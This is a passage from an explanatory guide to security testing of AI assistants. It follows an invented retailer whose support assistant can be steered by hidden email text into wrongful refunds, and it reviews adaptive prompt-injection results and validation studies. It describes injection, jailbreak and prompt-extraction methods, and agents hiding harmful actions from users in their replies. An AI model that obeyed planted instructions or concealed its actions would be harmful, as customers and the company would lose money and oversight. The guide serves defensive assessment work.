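Even a perfect formula would need consistent answers from the people who use it. Wunder and colleagues tested whether users of CVSS version 3.1 give consistent answers. They first talked to three experienced raters and surveyed 18 others to find out which metrics caused disagreement. Then, in an online survey in the winter of 2020/21, 196 CVSS users each rated four vulnerabilities of common types. These users had worked with CVSS for six and a half years on average.

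One flaw that the raters scored, in Google Chrome, lets a web page run hostile code. About 70% of them said the attack came over the network, and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers, about 60% chose local and 40% network. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, on which 1 is perfect. The Chrome ratings scored 0.33 and the Acrobat ratings 0.21, which the researchers class as poor. The official answers are network for Chrome and local for Acrobat, a distinction that even an experienced rater could miss.

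Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same four vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. Because the same people gave different ratings, differences in training or employer can't fully explain the inconsistency. The researchers found that it had more to do with the metrics than with personal factors such as work experience.

These results may not generalise well. The researchers deliberately chose metrics that experts had called difficult, so agreement on the others may be better. The participants were volunteers, and 30% had never read the official documents. Version 4.0 has also retired Scope, one of the metrics that caused trouble, but it kept the choice between network and local attacks. There is no comparable result here for raters using version 4.0.

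Of those surveyed, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. Participants reported that about ten people usually take part in a rating, so for many teams the scale is useful for structuring discussion even if its scores are inconsistent. A score that one person assigns in five minutes, roughly the average time for a rating, is much weaker evidence of severity than one reached through group discussion.

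Newer scales have less evidence supporting them. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that STRIDE-AI's scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgment, and they have not yet run their planned study with several assessors. Raters of AI findings probably agree less than raters of browser flaws, because they also have to decide what counts as a security problem.

### Whether repeatable means correct

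One response is to take judgment out of the calculation. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, propose a method that always gives the same rating for the same evidence. It works in four steps:

1. An assessor looks at specified evidence, such as configuration files and build logs, and scores each of 62 security controls from 0 to 3.
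2. Software combines these into a score for each defence in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The weakest mandatory control limits the score, and where several controls can substitute for one another, the strongest counts.
3. Fixed rules convert the defences into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique. If any core defence is missing, feasibility is 3. It falls to 0 only if all the core defences have full marks and the optional ones score at least 2.
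4. The system's owner supplies an impact level from 0 to 3, which the method reports separately from feasibility.

Huang and colleagues then used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules over every permitted input. All 302 checks passed, confirming that scores stay on the scale, every input gets an answer, the rules apply in the stated order, and a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. Few severity scales could be shown to have these properties. Keeping feasibility and impact separate also avoids the multiplication problem in the ratings themselves.

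They also applied the method to five open-source AI projects. When they raised selected controls to the top score on paper, the combined index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, a program for running models, and from 324 to 266 for a project called Cassava Example. The worst-case rating didn't change, because other core controls were still missing. We can learn little about security from these results, because the researchers had already used the solver to show that better controls can't raise feasibility, so the index could only fall or stay the same. They also gave every technique an impact of 2, since they couldn't see how anyone used the projects.

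This method also depends on judgment. People decide which defences are core, which controls count towards them, and what each control must look like to earn a 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and record these decisions in a versioned policy. They argue that once the policy is fixed, the evidence determines each control's score. But somebody still has to read the evidence and apply the rubric, just as CVSS assessors have to apply written definitions and official examples. A study like the one by Wunder and colleagues could test whether ten assessors would give the same 62 scores.

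A rating can be repeatable and still be wrong. Suppose the policy gives the retailer's refund control a 3 if the configuration contains a limit and a list of permitted callers. The refund service has both, so every assessor would rate the attack as hard, even though the service pays people who are owed nothing. The testers found F2 only because they sent the service a request. Assessors could also rate an attack as easier than it is, because a control that left no evidence in the files looks the same as a missing one.

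The method's rules are in writing, so once somebody finds a mistaken one, they can correct it for every later assessment. Huang and colleagues do not present feasibility as a probability of attack. The method is much better suited to tracking one system's controls over time than to judging a finding that testers have already demonstrated.

Whatever the scale, if people disagree about a finding's impact, the report should record the range and use the higher value in summaries for management. The retailer's team has two people rate each finding separately before they compare notes. For the refund attack, both choose a likelihood of 4. The tester gives an impact of 4, and the accountant gives a 5 because the company can't recall a refund once the bank has processed it. The team records a severity of 16 to 20, high to critical, along with the accountant's reason.

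## Planning fixes, retesting and accepting what remains

The refund attack is the retailer's most serious problem, with a severity of 16 to 20 out of 25. To fix it and the other findings, the retailer has to give every job an owner, a deadline and a budget, and work out which jobs have to be done first.

In step 14 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, the system's owner drafts this plan. The owner asks the security and IT departments whether each measure is feasible, effective and ready in time, and asks the risk managers whether it would reduce the risk to the business enough. The answers can differ. For example, a new email filter could be cheap, easy to install and ready in time but still not stop the company from making fraudulent payments.

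The retailer's plan, invented like the retailer, has five jobs:

| Job | Owner | Deadline | Cost | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2: make the refund service check who gets paid | The engineer who built the refund tool | Week 1 | Three days' work | Access to the order records |
| F1: keep email text away from the part that requests refunds | The assistant's team | Week 3 | Two weeks' work, and less personal replies | Nothing |
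| F1: have a person approve each refund | Head of customer service | Week 3 | Staff time, and slower refunds | A screen showing the original email and the order |
| F1: have a second person approve edits to help articles | Head of customer service | Week 3 | Slower updates | Nothing |
| F3: confirm that the system prompt holds no secrets | The assistant's team | Week 4 | An hour | The F1 work, which rewrites the prompt |

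F2 comes first because the retailer owns all the code, the work takes only days, and nobody has to wait for the model's provider. Fixing it also breaks the chain behind the refund attack. The team rated F1 alone at 8, so the attack's score should halve before anyone changes the assistant. F3 takes the least work but comes last, because otherwise somebody would have to check the prompt twice.

### Emergency, interim and permanent measures

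The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends taking emergency, interim and permanent measures in turn, and combining measures that prevent attacks with others that detect them and respond to them. A grid of the two divisions makes gaps easy to see. The retailer's grid for the refund attack looks like this:

| | Prevent | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Switch off automatic refunds | Accounts staff check recent refunds by hand | Ask the bank to stop payments it has not yet processed |
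| Interim | Staff make every refund themselves | Accounts staff compare each day's refunds with orders | A named person can block a sender |
| Permanent | Payee check, separated text, approval | The refund service raises an alert when it rejects a request | Staff can switch off the refund tool and leave the assistant running |

The assistant hasn't launched, so the emergency row applies only if another live system uses the same refund service. The interim measures need an end date because people get used to a workaround and stop asking when the permanent fix is due.

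The alert in the bottom row takes almost no effort to add. Once the refund service checks payees, a rejected request often means that the model has followed a stranger's instructions, so the security staff learn about an attack that did no damage. They still have to review each case, because an ordinary model error can also cause a rejection.

### Where to make the repair

A team can intervene in at least seven places. The most important difference between them is how much protection each still gives once the model does what an attacker wants.

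| Where | What it guarantees | Cost in usefulness | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software around the model | The rule holds whatever the model writes | Rejects unusual but genuine cases | The rule is incomplete, or another route avoids it |
| Permissions | The model cannot use what it cannot reach | Staff have to handle more requests | The attacker does harm within the permissions, such as a wrongful refund of 150 euros |
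| Human approval | Somebody had a chance to refuse | Delay and staff time | The approver is tired, rushed or misinformed |
| Filters | Nothing | Block some genuine customers | The attacker finds wording that looks harmless |
| Prompts | Nothing | Usually little | The attacker's text outweighs the instruction |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Nothing | The new model may do the job less well | New attacks succeed, or the next version behaves differently |
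| Withdrawing the function | Nobody can attack a function that is gone | The whole function | Another tool can do the same thing, or someone switches it back on |

"Nothing" means that the measure does not guarantee protection against a determined attacker, although it may considerably lower the attacker's success rate. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends several such measures, including input and output filters and a database of known attack prompts, because they can handle some variation in wording. But it warns that they may not reliably prevent attacks.

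A function can be restricted rather than removed. The retailer could let the assistant draft refunds for staff to send, or lower its refund limit from 200 euros to 20. Both options are worth costing before the team spends weeks on filters.

### How defences hold up when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had blocked nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

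Two of the defences alter the prompt by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated assistants come across planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. Against a model retrained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time, and combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

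These percentages don't measure the chance that a single hostile email works, because the attackers had large computing budgets and many attempts, and those attacking the filters could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. Someone who copies an email from a forum is a much weaker attacker, and Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the gap between 2% and 96% is a serious concern when planning a retest, because a defence can look nearly perfect against old attacks and offer almost no protection against new ones.

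Replacing the model can help more than rewording a prompt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, but success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, so most real attackers would find it harder to succeed.

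A different test can give a very different rate from the competition's 0.5%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under automated attacks on coding agents: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the competition's, but the attackers and tasks were different. A buyer comparing two models should therefore use results from the same test.

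*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that drew about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. With a selected set of those attacks, a single query got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of test cases, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both contests, and the newer ones may resist better, so the retailer has to measure how well its own model resists. Still, these results are a good reason to assume that a patient attacker will eventually get the model to obey.

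### Checks outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues explain the alternative using a rule from the 1970s. When a program reads untrusted data, it becomes only as trustworthy as that data and may no longer authorise important actions. Something outside the model has to enforce this rule because the model can't do so reliably.

Such a check works only if every request passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. The retailer's payee check can meet all three conditions fairly easily. A general set of rules for a complicated agent is much harder to verify, especially if a language model wrote them.

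External checks also have drawbacks. One system, CaMeL, completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. But no injection succeeded within the limits of its threat model. The drawbacks would be smaller for the retailer because it needs to control only one action.

There is still little evidence on how well these checks work against adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules, and found that it cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they wrote an attack with the defence in mind, the rate was 2.6%. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, so the lower rate probably reflects a weak attack or random variation. They used one small open model and one attack template, and they acknowledge that the result establishes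 very little.

The better argument for external checks is that ordinary code doesn't interpret the email's text. An attacker's email may lead a model to treat a refund as overdue, but a program that compares two different account numbers will still find that they don't match. External checks can still fail if someone labels untrusted text as trusted, for example because a user pastes it into a request. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of these systems are also weaker at preventing data leaks than at blocking actions.

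### Human approval

Approvers can't catch a harmful action if the information they see hides it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply, and they succeeded thousands of times. If the retailer's approvers see only the assistant's summary ("customer owed 180 euros, damaged parcel"), they will approve wrongful refunds along with genuine ones. They need to see the original email with any hidden text made visible, the order, and the account that would receive the money.

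Reviewers also need enough time to check each request. OWASP's AI Exchange advises testers to find out whether urgent wording, confusion or approval fatigue can get a bad request past people who would normally reject it. At the retailer, testers could add some wrongful refunds to the staging queue and count how many the staff stop. They should do this on a busy afternoon, because staff with only a few refunds to review are likely to check them carefully.

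### Repairing the support assistant

The engineer makes the refund service check that the order exists, belongs to the person getting the money and hasn't already been refunded. The service sends money only to the original payment method. It gets all these facts from the order and payment records, because a check that relied on the model's output for them would be useless. The service still can't verify whether a vase arrived broken, which is one reason to keep a human approver.

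For F1, the team splits the assistant's work between two calls to the model. The first reads the email, has no tools, and fills in a form with fixed fields such as the order number and type of complaint. The second receives the form, the customer's record and the refund policy, but not the email. Hidden text in the email can still cause the first call to fill in the form wrongly. The replies also become less personal, because the second call doesn't receive details such as the vase being a wedding present.

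On retest, the model still follows the hidden instruction and requests a refund in 3 of 60 runs (5%, with an interval of about 2% to 14%), compared with 12 of 60 before. If the true rate hadn't changed, a difference this large would appear only about one time in 40. No wrong refund goes through. The team lowers the likelihood from 4 to 3, because an attacker has to work harder. It also lowers the impact from 4 to 2, and the accountant now agrees with the impact score because no money leaves the company. The rating falls from 16 to 3 × 2 = 6, which is medium.

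### Why the payee check matters more than the lower rate

At a rate of 5%, a stranger who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting the model to obey at least once. Across the interval, that chance ranges from about 16% to 77%. If the retailer had fixed only F1, 100 emails would produce about five refunds, worth up to 1,000 euros. The attacker could still get the original 20 refunds by sending 400 emails, which costs almost nothing.

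If it had fixed only F2, the model would still request about 20 refunds per 100 emails, but the service would reject all those that break its rules. Fixing F2 therefore lowers the refund attack's rating from 16 to 8, while the work on F1 then lowers it only from 8 to 6.

The retest provides only weak evidence about the payee check, though. Three of the 60 runs produced a refund request, so at most three runs tested the check. By the formula for attacks that never succeed, three trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%. If a person also approved or rejected those requests, the runs may provide no evidence about the check.

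Evidence that the check works has to come from other sources. A second engineer reads the code, and the testers send requests directly to the refund service with the approval step switched off. They try the wrong payee, somebody else's order, an order already refunded, a refund of 201 euros, and two simultaneous requests for the same order. Each rule is ordinary code, so a few well-chosen requests are much more informative than hundreds of emails. But the simultaneous requests need many repetitions, because the timing may matter.

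### A sound retest

The testers first repeat the old attacks unchanged and judge the results in the same way. They should also run these attacks on the saved copy of the unrepaired system that same week. The provider may have updated its model since the first test, and the old system might now obey in only 5% of runs too. Without this comparison, the assistant's team could mistake the effect of the provider's update for the effect of its own repair. It's also better to retest F2 before anyone changes the assistant, so that the effects of the two repairs can be told apart.

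The testers should then try attacks that the people making the repairs have never seen. The repair team needs some examples to understand F1, but if it has all of them it may unintentionally build a defence that recognises only those emails, so the testers should hold some back. They should also create new attacks by learning exactly how the repair works and trying to get round it, as a determined attacker would. With the new design, they would target the form. One attack might put the instruction in the order-number field, and another might spread it over several emails. OWASP's AI Exchange warns that limits which hold in the first message may fail by the tenth.

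People outside the company can also supply ideas. Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found attack strategies that worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so testers may well learn something about one assistant from an attack on another. The contest has held new rounds up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty against agents as companies deploy them. It calls this the largest and most realistic exercise of its kind, though Reflection, the AI developer behind the report, is a co-sponsor of the bounty.

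The retest also has to include normal use, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the attack tests. The AI Exchange calls this positive testing and recommends it for the detection tools as well. The retailer's testers should send the same genuine complaints before and after the repair and count how many get the right answer, how many reach the wrong queue, and how long customers wait. They should include awkward cases, such as a customer who writes "please ignore my last email", which an overly sensitive filter may mistake for an attack.

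The poisoned help article needs a separate retest, because splitting the email from the refund request does nothing about false rules in an article. The testers check that an ordinary staff account can no longer publish an edit alone. They then have a second person approve the false rule, as if by mistake, and see what the assistant does. The result for emails (3 of 60) can't be used in place of this test.

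### Regression tests

The retailer should run its regression tests whenever somebody changes the prompt, tools, help articles or email software, and whenever the provider updates the model. If the provider allows it, the retailer should stay on a fixed model version until the new one passes the tests. It should also run a few tests every day in case the provider changes something without notice.

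The payee check is easy to test this way. Every forbidden request has to fail every time, and a single forbidden payment blocks the release.

F1 needs a different rule because the model already obeys about 5% of the time. A test that allowed no successes in 60 runs would fail about 95% of the time even if nothing had changed, and the engineers would soon ignore it or rerun it until it passed. The team could instead raise an alarm at seven successes, which would happen in about 3% of tests at a true rate of 5% and in about 97% if the rate went back up to 20%. This test is much less reliable for small changes. It would miss a doubling of the rate to 10% about three times in five, so the team should also look at the total over several weeks.

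The tests will go out of date as attackers find new methods. The AI Exchange recommends reviewing the selection regularly and keeping attacks whose risk the owner has accepted, since that decision may change. The retailer would keep its prompt-extraction tests for this reason. It should store all the test emails where the people writing the prompts don't routinely see them, so that the team doesn't end up tuning the assistant to the tests.

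Successful attacks can also become monitoring rules for the live system, as in the draft manual that NeuralTrust describes. For the retailer, the alert for rejected refund requests is probably more useful than such rules, because it works however the attacker phrases the email.

### Telling the model's provider

The retailer should report F1 to the provider as soon as triage confirms it, because a change to the model could take months and other customers may have connected the same model to their own payment tools. None of the jobs in the retailer's plan depend on the provider's reply.

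After the retest, the retailer sends the provider an update with the new rate, the model version and a short description of the separation. This helps the provider distinguish what its model does from what the retailer's software now prevents. If the provider says it has fixed the problem, the retailer treats the fix as a model update and runs the tests again.

How much to share depends on the recipient. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating AI company the attack data for its own models and for open-weight models, and government institutes in the UK and the US the full data set. They published the software for running the tests and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. On a smaller scale, the retailer can send the complete emails only to the provider and give a trade association or another customer just a description of the weakness and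 the repair.

The report should also go to anyone else whose product contributed. If a fault in commercial email software let hidden text reach the model, the software's maker needs to know. The retailer should log each report with the date, reference number and reply, because the person who accepts the remaining risk will want to know whether a fix is coming.

### Who accepts what remains

Two findings stay open: the model sometimes follows instructions from strangers, and anyone who tries can probably extract the system prompt (F3). F3 is easier to accept, because further protecting a prompt that contains no secrets would waste money. The team reads the final prompt line by line, confirms that it contains no passwords, personal data or confidential refund rules, and sets up an automatic search for these in every later edit.

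For F1, the head of customer service has to decide whether the company can accept a rating of 6. The AI Exchange suggests weighing the severity of the harm against how likely someone is to try the attack, assuming attackers know about it. Since anyone can email the retailer, the head of customer service should assume that the model will sooner or later follow an attacker's instructions, and consider what would happen next. A quick alert and response can also be a reason to accept a risk, provided someone has tested them.

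Whoever signs to accept a remaining risk has to be able to refuse it and pay for the alternative. The testers and the security department should advise but not sign, because they control neither the budget nor the launch. The head of customer service can sign for a medium risk, and an executive should sign for anything high or critical. In the Japanese guide, executives approve the improvement plan before anyone has carried it out. That approval can't also count as acceptance of the remaining risk, because nobody yet knows how large that risk is.

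The retailer attaches the testers' retest report to the acceptance, along with any objection from the security department. For F1, the text could be as short as this:

> The assistant still obeyed instructions hidden in an email in 3 of 60 test runs. The refund service rejects payments to the wrong person, and a member of staff approves every refund. The head of customer service accepts the remaining risk for six months. The acceptance ends earlier if the tests fail after a model change, if the refund limit rises, if the assistant gets a new tool, or if anyone removes the approval step.

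The last condition is probably the one that will matter. In a busy month, somebody will notice that staff approve nearly every refund and suggest skipping approval for small amounts. That may be sensible, but the payee check alone can't detect a false complaint from a real customer, so the head of customer service would have to make the decision again.

The document should also list what the assessment couldn't rule out, such as a leak of customer records at a true rate of up to about 4.9%. Small samples can't lower that limit much. Instead of asking somebody to sign off on the risk, the retailer may prefer to add another software check that lets the assistant open a customer's record only after the sender has logged in.

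## How a methodology is validated

The retailer's assessment seems to have gone well, but this doesn't show that working in phases was the reason. Two good testers without a method might have sent the same emails and found the missing payee check in half the time. The team may also have missed a weakness, and its records would look equally orderly whether or not it had.

### What it means for a methodology to work

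"It works" can mean at least five things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| The method finds weaknesses | A system with weaknesses that someone else already knows, and a count of those the team missed | A long list of findings |
| Different teams reach similar results | Several teams that assess the same system separately | Two reviewers who agree on whether a run succeeded |
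| Its ratings predict harm | Ratings made in advance, compared with later losses or with damage measured on a realistic copy | A formula that always gives the same answer |
| Its fixes last | New attacks, months later, on the system as it is by then | Old attacks that fail on the day of the repair |
| It beats unstructured testing at equal cost | Teams with and without the method, assigned at random and given the same hours | One system before and after a repair |

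A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if its checklist leaves out tools, the teams that follow it may all overlook the refund service and still produce reports that agree with each other.

The claim about ratings is the hardest to test on live systems. Companies tend to fix the findings with the highest ratings first, so those findings may never cause harm, and the ratings will look wrong because people acted on them. Studying only the findings that stayed open doesn't solve this, because companies leave findings open for reasons that also affect the harm. Measuring the damage on a copy of the system avoids the problem, but it can't show how many real attackers would attempt the attack.

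A comparison of methodologies at equal effort has to count the time spent on paperwork. If one team spends four of its 15 days on a threat model and another spends all 15 attacking the system, the fair test is which team knows more about the system at the end.

### The STRIDE-AI case study

The evidence for STRIDE-AI is a single case study, in which the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from 2024, in a sandbox. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products, and its input included customer emails. The researchers assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers independently classified the 150 responses and settled disagreements by consensus.

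The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and rewrote the system prompt so that retrieved text appeared between tags marking it as a user's email. The table shows the published rates and the number of successful runs each would imply.

| Category | Before | Implied runs | After | Implied runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 21 of 30 | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| Payload splitting (an instruction spread over parts of an email) | 90% | 27 of 30 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
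| Context manipulation | 80% | 24 of 30 | 15% | 4.5 of 30 |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 25.5 of 30 | 20% | 6 of 30 |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 22.5 of 30 | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| Overall | 80% | 120 of 150 | 15% | 22.5 of 150 |

At least four of these rates can't be exact, because they don't correspond to a whole number of successful runs. Counting prompts instead of runs wouldn't make them exact, because ten prompts allow only multiples of 10%. The researchers most likely rounded to the nearest 5%. In that case, the true totals were 119 to 121 successes before the changes and 22 or 23 after them, which hardly affects the conclusion. But the rates would be exact if each category had 20 runs, with every prompt run twice instead of three times. Publishing the counts would show which explanation is correct.

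### What the fall from 80% to 15% can show

The chatbot very probably became more resistant to these prompts. Even if the three runs of each prompt always gave the same result, so that there were only 50 independent trials, the 95% interval for the later rate would be about 8% to 27%, well below 80%.

It is less clear that the two changes caused the whole improvement. Both apply to retrieved text, yet the success rate for direct jailbreaks fell from 70% to 10%. A direct jailbreak normally arrives in the user's message, which neither change would affect. The researchers may have delivered every prompt by email, or the new system prompt may have contained other improvements. Something else may have changed between the two tests. The researchers could have ruled out this last possibility by attacking the unrepaired chatbot again alongside the repaired one, but they report no comparison group.

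The case study also has no comparison team that used another method or no method at all. The 80% and 15% figures describe a chatbot before and after a repair that many people unfamiliar with STRIDE-AI would also have tried. The improvement also comes from mitigation and reassessment, which are not among the method's six phases.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz conclude that their threat model correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. That was easy to predict for a chatbot that reads strangers' emails, since OWASP already ranked prompt injection first in its list. The results also don't distinguish indirect injection from the other categories as a critical risk, because attacks in every category succeeded at least 70% of the time, and indirect injection had the second-lowest success rate. A harder test would be whether the threat model helps an auditor find a weakness that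 the standard lists omit.

The paper also doesn't report retesting the chatbot with prompts that the people who repaired it hadn't seen. Such prompts matter because the repair put tags around untrusted text, a kind of defence that adaptive attackers nearly always beat in tests by Nasr and colleagues. The paper doesn't report whether the chatbot still answered ordinary questions correctly, or whether the reviewers knew which version had produced each response. Reviewers who know that a system has just been repaired may judge a borderline answer more leniently.

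At a 15% success rate, ten independent attempts still have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker could do as well with ten attempts after the repair as with one before it. The paper also doesn't break the results down by prompt, so readers can't tell whether a few prompts still work every time.

The paper calls the study an initial validation and gives its reliance on one sandbox case with one model as the main limitation. It leaves open whether the result would carry over to other models or to large companies' systems, and the study used no real user data. The framework doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or attacks through images and sound, and the planned study of its scoring hasn't been done. This account of the limits is fair, but it fits badly with the paper's closing claim to provide "a strong foundation for enterprise auditing".

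### Comparison by feature table

The other support for STRIDE-AI is a comparison table that the paper's own text contradicts. The table lists no limitation for STRIDE-AI and presents it as unifying all the other frameworks. It gives "LLMs only" as the key limitation of OWASP's list, but STRIDE-AI is also currently optimised for language models, according to the paper's limitations section. The table also describes Microsoft's red teaming as resource intensive, but the paper reports no hours or costs for STRIDE-AI, so the two cannot be compared on resources.

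Papers that propose a method often include a table comparing its features with those of rival methods. The author's own method nearly always comes out ahead, because the author chooses which features to compare. These tables can help readers find out what each method covers. For example, a buyer who wants a retest can rule out a method that doesn't include one. But a tick in a column doesn't show that the feature helps anyone find a weakness. The tables would be more informative if authors included a column in which their own method does badly, or let the developers of the rival methods fill in their own rows.

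### Japan's trial of its guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) tried its fifteen steps on a working system because it thought the attack phase needed more practical instructions. The system was a chatbot that searched internal documents to help a company's employees with security work. The results are in the sample final report that accompanies the Japanese edition of the institute's guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025).

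The team turned seven risk scenarios into 21 attack scenarios and dropped three of them. An automated tool first sent about 10,000 attack prompts to the model alone. The team then attacked the whole system with 100 procedures, and seven worked or possibly worked.

| Procedures | Tried | Worked or possibly worked |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified during testing | 12 | 1 |
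| Added during testing | 27 | 2 |

The team grouped the seven results into three weaknesses: prompt injection, poor filtering of confidential documents, and a possible leak of the system prompt. Only a procedure added during testing revealed the possible leak, so the team would have missed it if they had kept strictly to their plan. This is modest evidence for letting testers depart from the plan.

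The trial also came close to measuring what the method misses. Beforehand, the team assumed that someone had filed a confidential document in the wrong place and that an attacker had planted a poisoned one. AISI Japan says it set these conditions deliberately so that attacks would succeed. The attacks exposed the confidential document. None of the three weaknesses concerns the poisoned one, perhaps because a poisoned document does its damage by making answers false, and the team did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true. But the report doesn't present the two documents as a test of the method, and at least some of the testers probably knew about them.

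The final report also lowered the ratings for one risk without giving a reason. Before testing, the team rated the risk from a wrongly filed confidential document as high in both feasibility and impact. After an attack had exposed such a document, the report rated both as medium. The testing could not have shown that misfiling was unlikely, because the team had assumed from the start that a document was misfiled. Perhaps the team knew the system better by then, but without an explanation, readers can't learn much about whether early ratings predict later ones.

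AISI Japan acknowledges that the red team did not always prove that an attack had succeeded, that the example doesn't establish whether the attacks were sufficient in number or coverage, and that other weaknesses may exist. The trial shows that an organisation can carry out the attack steps and produce the required documents. However, it involved one system and one red team, and the final report proposes improvements without testing them, so the trial can't show whether fixes last or whether a freer approach would have found more weaknesses.

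### Early testing of an assurance framework

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) states more clearly than most what its evidence can't show. It presents a framework for outsiders who examine both how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system performs. The framework covers much more than security and includes interview questions, a report template, and a grid that grades each practice at one of four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

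Two members of the research team tested the framework by applying it to a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people who built, ran or used these systems. The researchers also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who saw a ten-minute presentation and then said how usable and effective they expected the framework to be. The paper reports early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations, and able to identify problems specific to each system.

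The housing tool provides a better test than the document tool, because the researchers had used the document tool to design the grading grid and improve the interview questions, so the framework would naturally fit it. The researchers applied the framework themselves in both cases, so the pilots show little about how an outsider would manage with only the written instructions. Some of the experts came from the researchers' professional network, and none of them used the framework. Although the framework covers the communities that a system affects, none of the 11 interviewees represented them.

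Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. They write that a true test of effectiveness would be a long-term randomised study. Assessors would diagnose a system's problems, help the organisation fix them, and return repeatedly to see whether the system had improved more than it would have under another approach or the organisation's usual practice. They leave that study to others because it would take years. Even so, they offer more evidence than most. In an earlier review they cite, about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

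### Measuring what an audit misses

An assessment of a real system can't show what it missed, because nobody has a full list of the system's weaknesses. One way around this is to test assessors on old software with known flaws. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 publicly reported vulnerabilities from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. They kept a vulnerability only if it could cause real harm, the old version still ran, and a program outside the audit could check whether an attack had worked. They also ran a known exploit against each one before including it.

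The auditor gets the source code and a running copy, but no hint about the vulnerability. The researchers' own AI auditor, AgentXploit, has one agent that reads the code and proposes attack routes, and another that tries them. An audit counts as a success only if AgentXploit proposes the right route and then makes the attack work on the running copy.

Over three rounds, AgentXploit succeeded on 59.3% of the vulnerabilities. The benchmark can also show where an audit fails. The first agent found 71.8% of the routes, and the second agent exploited 88.0% of the vulnerabilities when it received a description of each one. In the first round, 20 of the 29 failures occurred because the first agent had not found the route. Improving code reading would therefore help more than improving attacks, at least for this auditor.

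Liang and colleagues also account for how much text an agent processes, which most validation studies leave out. They compared AgentXploit with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the same model. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of the vulnerabilities with its default budget. When allowed to process as much text per task as AgentXploit, it succeeded on 46.3%, still 13 percentage points below AgentXploit.

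However, Codex had the same limit and didn't use all of it. It processed about 76,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task on average, compared with 108,000 for AgentXploit, and finished in less than half the time. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect AgentXploit's longer running time more than its method. The researchers acknowledge that the two systems also differ in their prompts, tools and stopping rules, so the experiment can't show how much the two-agent structure contributed.

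The benchmark has other weaknesses. One project supplied 22 of the 72 vulnerabilities, and in the first round AgentXploit succeeded on 86% of those but only 48% of the rest. The model may also have read about some of the vulnerabilities in training. To test for this, the researchers renamed functions, removed comments and moved files in 20 of the tasks, and the share of routes found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. That is reassuring, but a model could still recognise the logic of a familiar flaw. Liang and colleagues built both the benchmark and the best-performing auditor, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

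Counting how many known flaws a method finds doesn't measure its false alarms or new discoveries. For one project, the researchers checked all five of AgentXploit's candidate routes and rejected two. Across four projects, AgentXploit also found eight vulnerabilities that weren't among the 72 known ones. A good study would separately report known flaws found, false alarms, and additional real flaws.

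This kind of test can't show whether a team set a sensible scope or wrote a report that anyone acted on. But it would work for human teams too, and a method whose users missed half the known flaws would have a serious problem, however good its templates were.

### Several teams on the same system

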